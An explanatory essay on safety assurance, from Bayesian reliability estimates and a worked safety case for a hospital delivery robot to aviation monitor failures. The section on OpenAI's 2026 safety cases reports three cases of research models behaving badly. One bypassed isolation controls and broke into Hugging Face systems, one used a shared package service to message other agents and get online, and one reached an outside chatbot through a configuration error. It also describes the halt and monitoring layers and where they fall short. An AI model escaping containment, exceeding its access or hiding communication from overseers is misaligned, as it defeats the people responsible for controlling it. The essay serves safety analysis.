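Once the check is in use, its record provides further evidence. Bayesian inference, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, starts from a prior, which describes earlier beliefs. A full prior for a failure rate assigns a probability to every possible rate. Few engineers have such detailed beliefs, but a proof might justify a partial one, such as 90% confidence that the check is perfect.

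Conservative Bayesian inference uses only this partial belief. It takes the worst result over all priors consistent with that belief. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies the method to robots whose data include no catastrophic failures, because a single one would end the data collection.

Suppose the check then handles 1,000 demands without failing. The remaining 10% of belief could be on any failure probability x. If x were large, the check would probably have failed by now, and if x were tiny, it would hardly matter. The worst case is in between, at about one in 1,000. An imperfect check with that x has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 demands, so the probability that the check is imperfect falls to

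0.1 × 0.37 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.039.

Multiplying by x gives a failure probability for the next demand of about 4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 25,000.

An assessor who had no proof and initially considered every failure probability equally likely would estimate a failure probability of about one in 1,000 from the same record. The conservative method gives about one in 3,600 if the assessor was already 50% confident that the system was perfect, and about one in 270,000 if the assessor was 99% confident. Without any prior confidence in perfection, the method gives no useful answer, because under the worst prior the system is bad and has been lucky.

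*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out that the worst prior also depends on the claim. Failure-free operation, however long, cannot raise the conservative probability that the check is perfect above the original 90%, because the other 10% could be on a flaw too rare to have caused a failure yet. The same record can therefore support a strong claim about the next demand without adding any support for a claim about all future demands.

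More successes can weaken the conclusion if the runs might not be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, for a conservative assessor, an ever longer record without failures eventually lowers confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit. This happens because an extremely long record also fits a system whose failure rate is slightly above the limit but whose successes come in streaks. For the robot, 1,000 stops in one corridor on one dry afternoon may be little better evidence than a few. Engineers can reduce this problem by spreading the runs over different buildings and seasons.

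### A small safety case for the braking robot

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Such reports are common in aviation and nuclear power.

A short safety argument for the robot could look like the following example, in which the test results are invented. The robot delivers medicine in the corridors of one hospital at up to 2 m/s. Its check assumes that it decelerates at 2 m/s² or more and that people approach at up to 2 m/s. By the formula for moving people, it has to start braking 1 + 2 = 3 m from a person. The main claim is that the robot moves into something or someone in fewer than one encounter in 1,000.

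| Supporting claim | Basis | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The robot sends the brake command whenever the reported gap is too small | Proved | A machine-checked proof about the last step of the program |
| 2. Nothing the robot learns can alter or bypass that step | Proved | A proof about its memory, on top of a verified kernel |
| 3. If the other claims hold, the robot is standing still whenever it touches something | Proved | The braking theorem |
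| 4. The brakes and the floor deliver at least 2 m/s² | Tested | 10,000 braking tests, some on mopped floors, without a failure |
| 5. The sensors never report a gap larger than the real one | Tested | 10,000 trials with people, beds and glass doors, without a failure |
| 6. Nothing approaches faster than 2 m/s | Tested | 10,000 observed encounters without an exception |
| 7. The floor and brakes have not become worse since the tests | Monitored | The robot measures its deceleration at every stop and reports a decline |
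| 8. The tests resemble normal use, and collisions are the harm that matters most | Judged | A review by nurses, cleaners and an outside engineer |

For each tested claim, the engineers are 95% confident that it fails in fewer than three encounters in 10,000. Adding the limits for the three claims gives fewer than nine failures in 10,000, which meets the target. But the three 5% doubts also add up, to 15%, so confidence in the total is 85%. If the engineers allow 1% for a mistake in the proofs and 5% for a mistake in claim 8, confidence falls to 79%, with the proofs accounting for only one of the 21 points of doubt.

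Claim 6 is likely to fail first, because hospital staff run to emergencies. Even one runner in 10,000 encounters would raise its bound to nearly five in 10,000 and the total to about 11 in 10,000, which misses the target. One possible remedy is to limit the robot's speed to 1 m/s. According to the braking-distance formula, it could then still brake at 3 m and stop in time for someone approaching at 5.5 m/s.

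None of the claims is about the robot's granules, so the robot can keep learning without anyone redoing the safety case, as long as the proofs still apply to the program that runs. This applies only to collisions. If the hospital also wants assurance that the robot delivers the right medicine to the right ward, the argument has to cover what the robot has learned, and most of the evidence will come from tests.

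### Placing little trust in learned components

The robot's safety case follows what Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call the dependability perspective. Their report *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* starts from the principle that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence, so engineers must thoroughly understand how critical components work. They consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning, because developers produce the internal workings by experimenting on a limited set of examples, and the result is opaque. They propose trusting learned components as little as possible and surrounding them with a hierarchy of simpler systems.

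However, the simpler systems need information about what is happening. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) notes that every interactive system needs an accurate model of its world, and that in self-driving cars a learned perception system builds this model. From the dependability perspective, nobody can assure the model's accuracy. A check that relies on such a model inherits its errors, however good the proof about the check is.

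A delivery robot can partly avoid this, because a laser scanner measures the distance to most objects without recognising them. A car on a motorway cannot brake hard for every floating plastic bag, so its check has to tell a bag from a child, which probably requires a learned component.

In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) object that attention is shifting from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". Their advice to focus on safe use works best where the dangerous actions are few and easy to recognise. It is harder to follow for a general assistant, because simple checks cannot determine what a text means.

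### Safety cases at OpenAI in 2026

AI companies have begun to use the language of safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation.

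In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, an OpenAI research model bypassed the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI was delaying its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

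OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's four current layers of safeguards: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. When employees and then the public start to use the model, more depends on the model's own behaviour. OpenAI conducts a safety review before each move to the next stage.

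The evidence for these reviews comes from experience. OpenAI tests whether a model evades restrictions, replays records of earlier programming work to see how the model would have acted, and has teams of its strongest models attack the isolation measures. It monitors all use of frontier models inside the company, and outsiders test the most capable ones before release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes four outside organisations that also evaluate its models and safeguards. The account in 日本時事新聞 mentions no formal proof, so on this evidence the company's public safety argument includes almost none.

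Yet some of the safeguards would suit proof well. OpenAI's "Control Room" is supposed to stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The delay arises because the servers store their permission to run the model and recheck it only periodically. In a simplified version, a server may produce output only if it has confirmed its permission within the last 35 seconds. To produce output more than 35 seconds after the order, a server would have to confirm its permission after the order, when it would be refused. So no server can produce output that late. The proof assumes that the clocks are accurate, that the order takes effect at once, and that all output passes through these servers.

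Such a proof would not cover the slowest part of the response. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the task was stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI has since made the shutdown automatic when it detects that a model has reached the internet, but the 35-second limit still starts only when a person or an automatic system gives the order.

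The July incident also resembles the shared sensor problem. OpenAI had isolated its agents from each other and from the internet, but they all used the same internal service for software packages. The model used that service to pass messages between agents and to get online, so one weakness defeated both protections. A proof that each protection worked as specified might not have revealed this unless the specification covered the shared service.

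Specialists in safety engineering question how AI researchers construct these arguments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises existing outlines of safety cases for alignment and uses established methods to develop a case about deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction. Proof is currently of little use on these questions, since nobody has a formal definition of deception that covers everything a model might write.

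### Can a proved part create false confidence?

When a safety argument combines proof with weaker evidence, people may trust the whole system because of its strongest part. For example, a hospital manager who hears that the robot is "formally verified" may not ask what the proof assumes about the hospital's floors.

For the shared scanner, replacing a check that has a 1% chance of being imperfect with a flawless one lowers the bound on failures by only 9%. If the change reassures the manager enough to double the robot's working hours, the expected number of accidents will rise.

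A monitor can cause a failure even when it works exactly as specified. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument screens temporarily went blank. A monitor that treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data had triggered a reset, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Proving that the monitor followed its rule would not have prevented the reset, because the rule was wrong for that situation. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that there is little point in demanding near-certainty that a monitor is perfect if the property it checks is a poor indicator of danger.

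Defenders of proof can reply that tests mislead people too. A record of 3,000 successful stops can mislead someone who doesn't know that all the floors were dry. A proof at least comes with explicit assumptions, and a safety case lists them in the same table as the claims that are untested or rest only on judgment. This is a good reply for assessors who read the table, but not for the many buyers who will see only the label.

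Assessors can also limit how much credit they give any argument. In Britain, they commonly refuse to accept a claimed failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, however strong the evidence looks, because some doubt about the requirements always remains. This limit prevents a developer from using a proof about one component to claim a risk of one in a billion for the whole system.

The choice of which property to prove matters too. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge had given the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored for low fuel, but the warning computer used its signal only if both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

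Littlewood and Rushby argue that a monitor should check properties taken from the safety case of the whole system. Checking how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, for example, could have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight. The delivery robot's monitor would likewise check the actual gap and deceleration, as well as whether the program sent its brake command. A label such as "proved to stop in time on floors that allow deceleration of at least 2 m/s², if its sensors work" would also be more accurate than "formally verified".
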